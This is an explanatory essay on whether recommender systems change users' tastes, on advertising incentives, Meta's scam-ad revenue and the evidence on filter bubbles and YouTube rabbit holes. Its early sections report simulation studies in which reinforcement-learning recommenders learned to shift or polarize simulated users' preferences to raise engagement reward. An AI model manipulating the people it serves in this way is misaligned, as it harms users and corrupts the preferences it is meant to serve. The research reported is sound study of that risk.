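In the post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff (2021) asked whether anyone had shown that these systems were already doing so. He thought that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. He also distinguished new tastes from new information, since someone who discovers a YouTube channel and watches more of it may have wanted such a channel all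 along.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made Russell's argument more precise in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They point out that a system can improve its accuracy by predicting its users better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". It can occur without changing anybody's mind. For example, if a news site drives away its moderate readers, the remaining ones will be easier to predict.

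In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes change in response to recommendations. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which seeks the best response to its next recommendation, with one that uses reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The simulated users started with similar tastes and chose more predictably if those tastes shifted in certain ways. They also tended to adopt tastes that suited what the feed showed them.

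The table gives the total value of recommendations per simulated user, measured by three standards. The last column uses the tastes users would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

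The recommender trained with reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept tastes much closer to what they would have been without the recommender's influence.

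Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, focus on deliberate-looking strategies. They define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences. The football recommender changes its user but does not tamper with them by this definition, because it follows the same rule in both halves of the table.

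In one simulation, a reinforcement learner recommended 30 political posts to each of five types of user. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users prefer their own side more strongly. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's left-wing click rate to 75%, the most the simulation allowed, those eight posts would get about one click and 22 left-wing posts would get 16 or 17, for a total of about 17.

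The learner found a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's side, the second quarter showing mostly posts from the other side, and the second half showing posts the user now liked more than before. It did not use this strategy on centrists, whom it could not polarize. A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore added little reward, but the learner developed the strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

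### When a change of taste is a harm

A user who discovers jazz through a recommendation has also changed, but few people would call that manipulation. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts can be good. For example, a collision alarm is meant to prevent crashes, which changes the data it receives. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders frustrate people's desires about what to want, but also help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are.

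Carroll and colleagues list some changes in taste they consider fairly safe and penalize departures from them, which avoids having to define a bad change. Their main standard is how tastes would develop under random recommendations. This is practical but odd, since nobody lives with a random feed, and a person who had one might never discover jazz. They acknowledge that the method will penalize some harmless changes. A platform could instead ask users whether they are glad their tastes changed, but the feed that changed their tastes may also have changed their answer.

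### The objection that rankers are short-sighted

All the evidence in these papers for manipulation that looks deliberate comes from simulations whose designers made manipulation possible. Krueger and colleagues built drift into their simulated users, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would lead to manipulation, and Kasirzadeh and Evans decided what would polarize people. The simulations prove that such strategies can emerge when they increase the algorithm's reward, but not that they increase it on YouTube.

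Most deployed rankers do not plan. They score posts by the user's likely immediate reactions, as Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, and X's formula has no term for what the user will enjoy next month. Nothing in this kind of scoring favors showing a left-wing user eight right-wing posts that they will ignore, so Russell's argument, as he stated it, does not apply to these rankers.

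There are exceptions. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described long-term optimization as a growing trend, citing work by YouTube and Meta. A reply to Freitas-Groff's post pointed out that Facebook had tried using reinforcement learning to choose which notifications to send, although a shorter-sighted method might have worked equally well.

A company can select for changes in users even if no model plans them. It A/B tests several versions of a ranker on different groups of users and keeps the one that performs best. It then retrains that version on the behaviour of users whom the ranker has already influenced.

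Suppose the football platform tests its exaggerating recommender against one that matches the feed to its estimate of each user's tastes. In the first round, users finish 58% of videos with the exaggerating version and 54% with the other. If tastes are fixed, the lead shrinks to about two points by round five. If tastes move, it grows to 15 points (68% against 53%). The engineers see only that users finish more videos with the exaggerating version, which is true in both cases. But if that version changes users' tastes, its lead is large enough to outweigh quite serious drawbacks elsewhere.

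Krueger and colleagues provide the closest experimental support for this reply. They gave software learners a game in which cooperating lost a learner half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. They set the learners to maximize only their score in the current round, so they should never have cooperated, and most simple ones did not. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often began to cooperate, because those that happened to do so scored better and were copied.

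The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where selection made the recommenders more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The method was population-based training, which selects far more often and more directly than a company choosing between two versions of a feed. The comparison with A/B tests is therefore an argument by analogy.

The short length of launch experiments also limits the argument, because they can select only for changes in users that appear within a week or two. A series of launches could still change users a lot if each winning version shifted them slightly.

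Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. A platform would do the equivalent by repeatedly moving users between the versions it was testing. Rotation worked in the simple games but not in the simulated news service.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

The evidence on real people is patchy. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) divide the loop into three links: what people engage with affects what they see, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. They found some evidence for each link, but the effects were often small and depended on the setting. They knew of no recommender study that had tested all three links on real users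 with consistent measures. Small average effects could also hide large effects on a few people, or slow effects that build up over years.

They propose testing each link on one video platform over about six months. A browser extension could engage with extreme videos in the background to find out how the feed responds. Researchers could then change how extreme the videos in people's feeds are, survey those people's views before and after, and track what they watch next. They suggest that, for ethical reasons, the experiment should perhaps only make feeds less extreme.

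This would show whether the loop changes people, but not whether companies are selecting rankers that do so. To test for that selection, a platform could survey users' tastes before and after its A/B tests and compare versions that predict the next click equally well. If the winning versions regularly shift tastes more than the losing ones, the company is selecting rankers that change people. If winners and losers shift tastes equally, the change is a by-product of short-sighted ranking.

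The platform would also have to determine whether users' tastes had changed or only its estimates of them. It could show both groups the same feed after the test, ignoring everything it had learned about them. In the football example, the user with fixed tastes would still finish 60% of the football videos, while the user whose tastes had changed would finish about 74%. The comparison would have to include people who had stopped using the service, because a version that drives away unpredictable users can appear to have changed those who stay.

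## The view that advertising sets the direction

Critics of the advertising model think platforms go wrong when they test two versions of a feed and decide which to keep. Advertisers are the platform's customers and they buy its users' attention, so the company keeps whichever version yields more attention to sell. Even if the company understood its users perfectly and left their tastes alone, it would have no financial reason to care whether the feed was good for them, unless a bad feed made them leave.

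Meta, the largest social media company, gets over 97% of its revenue from advertising, according to *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026).

### When a worse feed earns more

An advertising platform's revenue is the product of four numbers:

**revenue = users × hours per user × adverts per hour × price per advert**

Suppose a platform has a million daily users, who each spend half an hour a day on it and see 40 adverts an hour. Advertisers pay $5 per thousand adverts, so the platform earns $100,000 a day. The company then changes the ranking to favour posts that start quarrels. As a result, 5% of users leave, and the rest stay 10% longer each day but enjoy it less.

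| | Users | Hours each | Adverts per hour | Price per thousand | Revenue per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 40 | $5.00 | $100,000 |
| New ranking | 950,000 | 0.55 | 40 | $5.00 | $104,500 |
| New ranking, and advertisers pay 10% less | 950,000 | 0.55 | 40 | $4.50 | $94,050 |

The new ranking earns an extra $4,500 a day, although 50,000 users have left and the other 950,000 have a worse time. The company would still earn more than before until about 9% of users had left, or more if those leaving were mostly light users. Advertisers have more power over the result, because the gain would disappear if they disliked the quarrels enough to pay 4.3% less.

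The company could also show more adverts, which users hardly seem to mind. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users and gave some of them a browser extension that cut the adverts they saw by 82%. Over six weeks, this group's time on Facebook rose by only 6%. In the researchers' model, a platform still has reason to limit adverts, because extra ones can lower the price of all of them and each user who leaves makes the platform less attractive to others. If adverts have so little effect on how long people stay, the posts between them presumably matter much more, which gives the company a strong interest in how posts are ranked.

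### What would change if users paid

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of advertising by asking what the same company would do if it charged its users instead. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two selves can easily be extended to include revenue. In that model, making the feed more moreish lengthened a session from 10 items to 11 but cut its net value to the user from 5 to 4. A company that earns the same amount from every item viewed would earn 10% more after the change. A company that charges for entry could charge up to 5 before the change but only up to 4 after it. Engagement peaks at 15 items, where the visit is worth nothing to the user, so nobody would pay for entry.

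*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion more generally. An advertising platform can profit from content that harms users if the content is complementary to time spent, that is, if it makes people want to stay longer even though it makes the visit worse. For example, someone may hate toxic posts but be unable to resist reading the comments underneath. Under a subscription, the company loses this incentive because harmful content reduces what people will pay.

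The result about subscriptions depends on leaving out network effects, which make a platform more valuable when other people use it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues add these in an appendix, where the most a user can get out of the platform is:

**v(h, a, Q) = max over q of [u(q, h, Q) − w(1 + a)q]**

Here q is how much content the user consumes, h is how harmful it is, and u is what the user gets from it. The time that adverts add to each unit of content is a, the cost of the user's time is w, and all users' total engagement is Q. Adding Q to the formula changes the subscription platform's incentives but not the advertising platform's. For example, if quarrels keep a minority posting all day and everyone else values a busy platform, the subscription platform may be able to charge more for a feed with quarrels in it.

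Subscriptions also protect users only from harms they notice. Someone who sleeps badly because of their feed but blames something else will pay as much for the feed as before.

### Adverts that mislead

Other economists attribute the harm to the adverts. In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) model one platform and one firm, whose product suits only some users. An advert gives each viewer a good or a bad impression of the product. Sophisticated users know how often adverts give a good impression of something that won't suit them. Naive users underestimate this, partly because they don't realise how closely companies tailor adverts to them.

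Suppose the product suits half of all users. The advert impresses 80% of the users the product suits and 40% of those it doesn't, but naive users think the second figure is 10%.

| Belief that the product suits them | Sophisticated | Naive |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advert | 50% | 50% |
| After a good impression | 67% | 89% |
| After a bad impression | 25% | 18% |
| Average over everyone who saw it | 50% | 61% |

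Sophisticated users make better choices after seeing the advert, but on average they are no keener on the product. In the model, demand rises linearly with belief, so the firm sells them no more in total than before. It gains only from naive users, so it will pay the platform only for reaching them.

Acemoglu and colleagues first consider a platform that must choose between adverts and a subscription. Unless naive users are almost as well informed as sophisticated ones, the platform chooses adverts and shows so many that sophisticated users stay away. Naive users end up worse off than if the platform did not exist, because they buy too much of the product. Sophisticated users also lose, because the firm selling it raises the price to exploit naive demand. If the platform can offer both plans, it sells subscriptions to sophisticated users and shows many adverts to naive ones, which usually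 increases the welfare losses. Competition between platforms does not fully solve the problem, because naive users overrate adverts and do not avoid the platforms that show the most. A planner who cared only about users would still show everyone some adverts, but would show fewer to naive users.

In this model, users spend a fixed amount of time on the platform and the content is just entertainment. The model therefore gives a reason to think that advertising harms people through what they buy, but not that it makes the feed worse. The strongest result, that adverts shown to sophisticated users earn nothing, also depends on linear demand, as the paper acknowledges.

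*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) deals with the content of the feed. It models a dominant platform competing with a weaker one for users, some of whom ignore the harm that content does them. In the model, the best outcome for users never occurs. Users leaving the dominant platform can even make things worse, because this can lead the platforms to show more harmful content.

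### The case for advertising

One large advantage of advertising for users is that they don't have to pay. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their Facebook experiment to simulate an advert-free version of the platform that charges everyone the same fee. Profits were about the same as with advertising, but users were worse off overall because fees deter people much more than adverts do. When the simulated platform offered both options, about 17% of users chose to pay. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar advantage in a model of AI chat services, where the users who value the service least get something under advertising but nothing under a pure subscription.

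The adverts themselves don't seem to burden users much. People who had most of their adverts hidden asked for no more money to give up Facebook for four weeks than people who saw them all. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that advertising is an efficient way for users to fund the platform, and that it does not appear to persist through exploitation.

But the simulations hold content quality constant. If critics are right that advertising leads companies to choose worse feeds, the comparison leaves out the main harm. Their claim depends on whether harmful content earns more.

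### Hiding toxic posts

The best experiment on this question took place in the summer of 2022. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The recruitment material did not mention toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. For the next six, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants.

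Software scored each text from 0 to 1, predicting what share of human raters would call it toxic. "Toxic" roughly meant rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, typically in under half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap. The platforms could not detect this and kept offering the same amount of toxic material. The extension hid about 7% of posts and comments, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

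| Effect of hiding toxic content | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Adverts per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

Facebook users spent only 9% less time on the site but saw 27% fewer adverts, probably partly because they viewed about a quarter fewer items in the main feed, where Facebook puts its adverts. To earn as much from these people as before, Facebook would have had to charge advertisers 37% more. The fall in adverts on Twitter was only marginally significant. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly rival social media, so a platform that cleans up its feed may lose some of its users' attention to competitors.

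Removing any posts from a feed built for engagement could lower engagement, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran an online survey with posts that no algorithm had chosen. Among the 4,120 people surveyed, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, so toxicity seems to attract people by itself. The size of the effect in the field is less certain, partly because the field experiment's participants were heavy desktop users. Under a stricter statistical test, the overall fall in engagement is also only marginally significant, although the fall on Facebook remains significant.

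It is harder to tell whether the toxic posts harmed their readers. In the survey, people seemed to want more money to read further posts like a hateful one than like a neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the amount they wanted, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining than a similar post without it. The field experiment found no change in well-being, but only about half its participants answered the survey that measured it.

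A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit and found that hiding toxic posts for six weeks made users more anxious and depressed. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding harmless posts at random did not have this effect. Users who stopped seeing toxic posts also became lonelier, perhaps because many of those posts came from people they knew and concerned things their friends were arguing about.

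The 2022 experiment is therefore good evidence that toxic posts earn money, at least on Facebook, but much weaker evidence that the company earns this money by making its users worse off. The posts also harm people who may never see them, since toxic posts made participants' own posts more toxic and other research links online hate speech to violence offline.

### What advertisers want

More engagement isn't always in advertisers' interests. Most brands would rather not appear next to abuse, a concern the industry calls brand safety. If advertisers were willing to pay 37% more for a feed without toxic posts, Facebook could afford to filter those posts out.

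Many advertisers raised concerns about brand safety after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and ad prices give some idea of how much they cared. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the average price of a thousand adverts on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They call the fall small by historical standards and suspect that advertisers are not very sensitive to toxicity. A 61% drop would still hurt any company that depended on advertising. These prices don't isolate the effect of content, because Musk changed many other things at the same time, and they exclude the business lost from advertisers who stopped buying altogether. But the recovery in 2024 suggests that any pressure advertisers put on prices was short-lived.

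Platforms can also satisfy advertisers without much change to what users see. When X moves unsuitable posts away from adverts, it protects the brand, but users still get those posts a little further down. Advertisers also cannot withdraw their money in protest if they don't know where it goes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite work by Ahmad and colleagues (2024), who found that advertisers were unaware of misinformation appearing near their adverts.

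### Fraudulent adverts on Meta

Some advertisers are criminals, and internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained in 2025 show how the company weighed their money against the harm they did. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces Reuters' reports on the documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion clearly suspicious scam adverts a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower, but declined to give it.

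Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected fraudsters more to win an auction, so an advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraud could keep buying adverts. The policy reduces the number of scam adverts but raises the income from each one that remains. Stone said tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower revenue overall. According to the documents, people who click on a scam advert are also likely to see more of them, because the system treats a click as a sign of interest.

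According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year. That was about $135 million, or less than 4% of what the clearly suspicious adverts would bring in over six months. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Another document compared expected fines of up to $1 billion with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk.

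In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned adverts' share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then told the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By the middle of 2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

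Unlike the toxic posts, these adverts plainly harm the people who respond to them, so it is hard to argue that Meta had misunderstood its users. The documents describe staff who knew about the harm, had tools that reduced it, and worked under limits tied to revenue. Legitimate advertisers also had some influence. In 2022, Meta told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, partly because those scams might upset advertisers.

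However, selling adverts does not force a company to tolerate this much fraud. Meta's staff concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Meta's consultants found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers and that Google required thorough identity checks. Both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising. Meta also planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

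Governments have begun to make scam adverts a greater financial risk for Meta. Rhode Island sued the company in October 2026, alleging that it profited from scam adverts and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). On 3 December the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of such adverts breaks EU law. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed 159 million scam adverts in the past year (ABC News, 2026, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*). The maximum fine is 6% of annual revenue, which for Meta would be at least $12 billion, far more than the company had expected to pay.

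### Services that sell no adverts

A serious objection to blaming advertising for engagement-based ranking is that public broadcasters also use engagement to choose what to recommend, and Netflix was personalising its recommendations when subscriptions were its only income. A subscription company can't observe how much someone valued a month of its service any better than Meta can, so it looks at what people watch and hopes that heavy users will renew. Ending advertising would not stop such a company from misreading its users or changing their tastes by accident.

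The business model matters more once the company discovers its mistake. Suppose a survey shows that people get nothing out of the 15-item session and would be much better off with the 10-item one. A subscription company gains by switching, since users will pay more for the better feed or cancel less often, but an advertising company that switches loses a third of its adverts.

Advertising companies correct mistakes that drive people away, if they are patient enough to notice them. Facebook's two-year experiment gave it a commercial reason to keep quality measures in its ranking. But patience doesn't help with a habit that brings people back every day and does them no good. A subscription company can also profit from that habit as long as the user keeps paying, but it earns nothing extra if the habit grows from one hour a day to two.

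Meta now earns money from both advertisers and subscribers, because it introduced a paid version without adverts in Europe. Longer sessions by subscribers bring it no advertising money, so it could afford to give them a less habit-forming feed. But a separate ranking would cost money to build and maintain, and the simulations suggest that only about one user in six would choose to pay. If Meta ranks posts the same way for everyone, subscribers avoid the adverts but still get a feed that Meta chose because it sells adverts.

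## The view that users' choices matter more, and the evidence on filter bubbles

The explanations based on misreading, feedback and advertising disagree about why platforms end up with bad feeds, but they all assume that the feed has a large influence on people. Sceptics doubt this. Suppose someone watches an hour of far-right videos every evening, most of them recommended by YouTube. If YouTube stopped recommending the videos, this person might still watch them for 55 minutes, because they may also subscribe to the channels, follow links to them from other sites and search for the presenters by name.

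Sceptics think that in most cases people who strongly want some kind of content will find it, and that a recommender is only one of several routes to it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, barely changed how much conspiratorial content people consumed overall, because Parler's users found it elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues want platforms and their critics to pay less attention to presumed biases in algorithms and more to why people make and want such content. One of them, Duncan Watts, also helped to run the MusicLab experiment, so a sceptic of this kind can still think that platforms influence which songs become hits.

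### A small and willing audience

Sceptics' best evidence comes from browsing records. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) found in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* that far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube. People's YouTube viewing also matched their political tastes elsewhere on the web.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that recorded the YouTube videos they opened and the recommendations beside them. Over about five months in 2020, 6% of participants watched at least one video from a channel that experts had classed as extremist, and 15% watched at least one from a milder group of "alternative" channels. 0.6% of participants accounted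 for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and 85% of the views of these channels' videos came from people who subscribed to at least one of them.

Answers to a 2018 survey helped predict who watched extremist channels. In the study's statistical model, people with the lowest hostile sexism scores spent about five seconds a week on these channels and those with the highest spent 51 minutes, though with a wide margin of error.

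### Polarization without social media

Sceptics also point out that polarization does not track social media use. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reported in 2017 that polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who used the internet and social media least. When they later compared twelve rich countries over about four decades, they found that affective polarization rose fastest in the United States, from about 27 points in 1978 to about 46 in 2016, though Facebook did not exist for most of that time. In several other countries, including Germany and Sweden, affective polarization fell while internet use spread.

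These trends make it unlikely that social media is the main cause of American polarization, but they are weak evidence that recommenders add nothing to it. Hostility that began online could reach older people through television, politicians or relatives. Cable news could also have driven the early rise in polarization, and ranked feeds could have added to it later.

### What personalization is worth

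If people mostly get what they want from a recommender, personalization should have some measurable value. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated this value for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They modelled how two million American users chose among about 7,000 titles, then simulated how engagement and concentration would change if simpler recommenders replaced the existing one. Engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which rises when a few titles take most of the viewing.

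| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Personalization by a standard method from about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Netflix's current recommender therefore spreads viewing over many more titles than a popularity chart would. Filter bubbles could still exist, because this spread describes the audience as a whole. If every user watched a different narrow genre, viewing would be spread over many titles even though each person's range was small.

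The researchers also estimated how much a recommendation changes what people choose. If one in 1,000 average users would watch a title on a given day without a recommendation, about three would watch it if it were recommended to them. But Netflix recommends the title to people who are likely to enjoy it. The study's averages imply that about 16 in 1,000 of these people would watch it anyway, and about 30 would watch it after a recommendation.

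A sceptic can point to the 16, who needed no prompting. But the other 14 are a problem for anyone who argues both that personalization is valuable and that recommenders have little effect, because a recommender can only help people find things to watch by changing what they watch.

Zielnicki and colleagues avoid precise claims about how much users benefit, because extra viewing can have several causes with different implications for welfare. This caution is wise, since in the model of the two selves a feed could lengthen sessions by half while its net value to the user fell to zero. All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor. But they did check their model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, and its predictions of how people would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86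 with the switching observed.

### What Pariser claimed

The internet activist Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got links about the spill and the other got information for investors. Pariser had also noticed conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberals. He feared that personalization would put each person in a separate world of information that they had not chosen and could not see from outside.

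To test this claim, researchers have to separate what is available on a platform, what the platform shows a person and what the person chooses. Suppose half the political posts on a platform lean left. A left-wing user follows accounts whose posts are 70% left-leaning, the ranked feed shows her 74%, and 85% of the posts she clicks on lean left. The recommender has added only four percentage points. A researcher who had only her clicks might blame the algorithm for the whole 35-point gap between those clicks and the posts available.

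*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) uses data on what Facebook showed all its active adult users in the United States in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning. About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three-quarters of their feed from their own side.

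These figures count everything a source posts, including non-political posts such as holiday photos. Political posts made up only about 7% of the median feed. The figures also do not separate the effect of users' choice of friends from that of Facebook's ranking. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review other research on Facebook in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* and conclude that personalization explains some, but not most, of the like-minded share. Nyhan and colleagues, who also ran an experiment that reduced this share, think their figures do not support the worst fears about echo chambers. Still, the median user saw more than three times as much from their own side as from the other.

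### Google Search

Pariser's example came from Google, where researchers have most cleanly separated what users are shown from what they choose. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used a browser extension to save more than 330,000 pages of results shown to volunteers around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. They also recorded which results the volunteers clicked on and which other sites they visited.

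Each news site's score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the difference between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| Gap between strong partisans | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the results Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they clicked on in those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

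The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* are about 0.03 apart on this scale, so Google was showing the two sides much the same news. Differences in people's search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained the small gap that remained. People's own choices made it two to three times as wide.

This is good evidence against Pariser's claim as it applied to political news on Google. It is weaker evidence about feeds, because someone who uses a search engine has already said what they want. TikTok's main page starts with no request, so much more is left to the recommender.

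### Rabbit holes on YouTube

Researchers have studied YouTube more than any other platform, mostly because of the claim, stronger than Pariser's, that its recommendations lead people down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos. Chen and colleagues searched their participants' browsing records for rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time to their definition.

| Conditions met so far | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
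|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they had been watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One visit in 10,000 is a small share, but 3% of American adults is more than seven million people. The conditions are also strict. If someone subscribed to an alternative channel because YouTube had recommended it, later recommendations of the same type would no longer count. This is one reason Chen and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

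They also found that about half the views of alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example through links on social media. The figure for mainstream news channels was similar, at 42%, so this finding supports the sceptics less than it might seem to.

In their 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to find out what people would have watched if they had let the recommender choose. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom watched a lot of far-right videos, and had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from each history. The first account then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The second switched to the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third to a random one from the sidebar, and the fourth to a random one from the homepage.

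The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to videos a moderate person had watched. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

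YouTube was therefore not pulling these viewers further to the right than they wanted to go. But the experiment cannot show what they would have watched without a recommender, because the real people had one too. Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos, three of them far-right, and a viewer always picks one of the three. An account that picks at random would get a far-right video only 10% of the time, so the recommender would appear to moderate what the viewer watches, even if the viewer would never have heard of those channels without the sidebar.

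The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender to show less of what it calls borderline content, and nobody can now rerun the earlier version. Studies of politics on YouTube don't settle whether other rabbit holes exist, such as those at issue in the EU's case against TikTok.

### Why automated accounts and real users give different answers

Audits with automated accounts have often made YouTube look worse. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on the site's recommendations, covers seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender in leading people to it.

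Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran one of the largest audits since then, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They gave each of 100,000 automated accounts a political leaning by having it watch 100 videos, then followed YouTube's recommendations for 20 more. For accounts trained on very right-wing videos, the first video on the homepage was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time. For very left-wing accounts, the figure was 58%.

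The recommendations hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 to +1, recommendations to very right-wing accounts went from 0.77 to 0.79, and those to very left-wing accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79. Conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but over 32% of the accounts came across at least one.

The last two figures are compatible because small chances add up. If each of 20 recommended videos has a 2% chance of coming from a problematic channel, an account that watches them all has a 33% chance of meeting at least one. A real user who got the same recommendations but skipped nine in ten of the problematic ones would have only a 4% chance of watching any. Such skipping could explain much of the gap between the 32% that Haroon and colleagues found and the 3% that Chen and colleagues found, though the two groups also used different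 definitions and studied different periods.

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to reach a similar explanation. Because the simulated recommender learned from people with similar histories, an account that accepted every suggestion ended up with niche content. When simulated users instead chose what they valued most, they rarely picked such content, and the recommender could then learn to suggest it less.

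Audits therefore measure what a platform recommends, and browsing records show which recommendations people follow. But few real people behave like the accounts in Haroon and colleagues' audit, which watched 100 political videos in a row from one side, for 30 seconds each. The browsing studies of YouTube left out phones, and people with extreme views may be less willing to let researchers track their browsing.

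### A tilt is not a bubble

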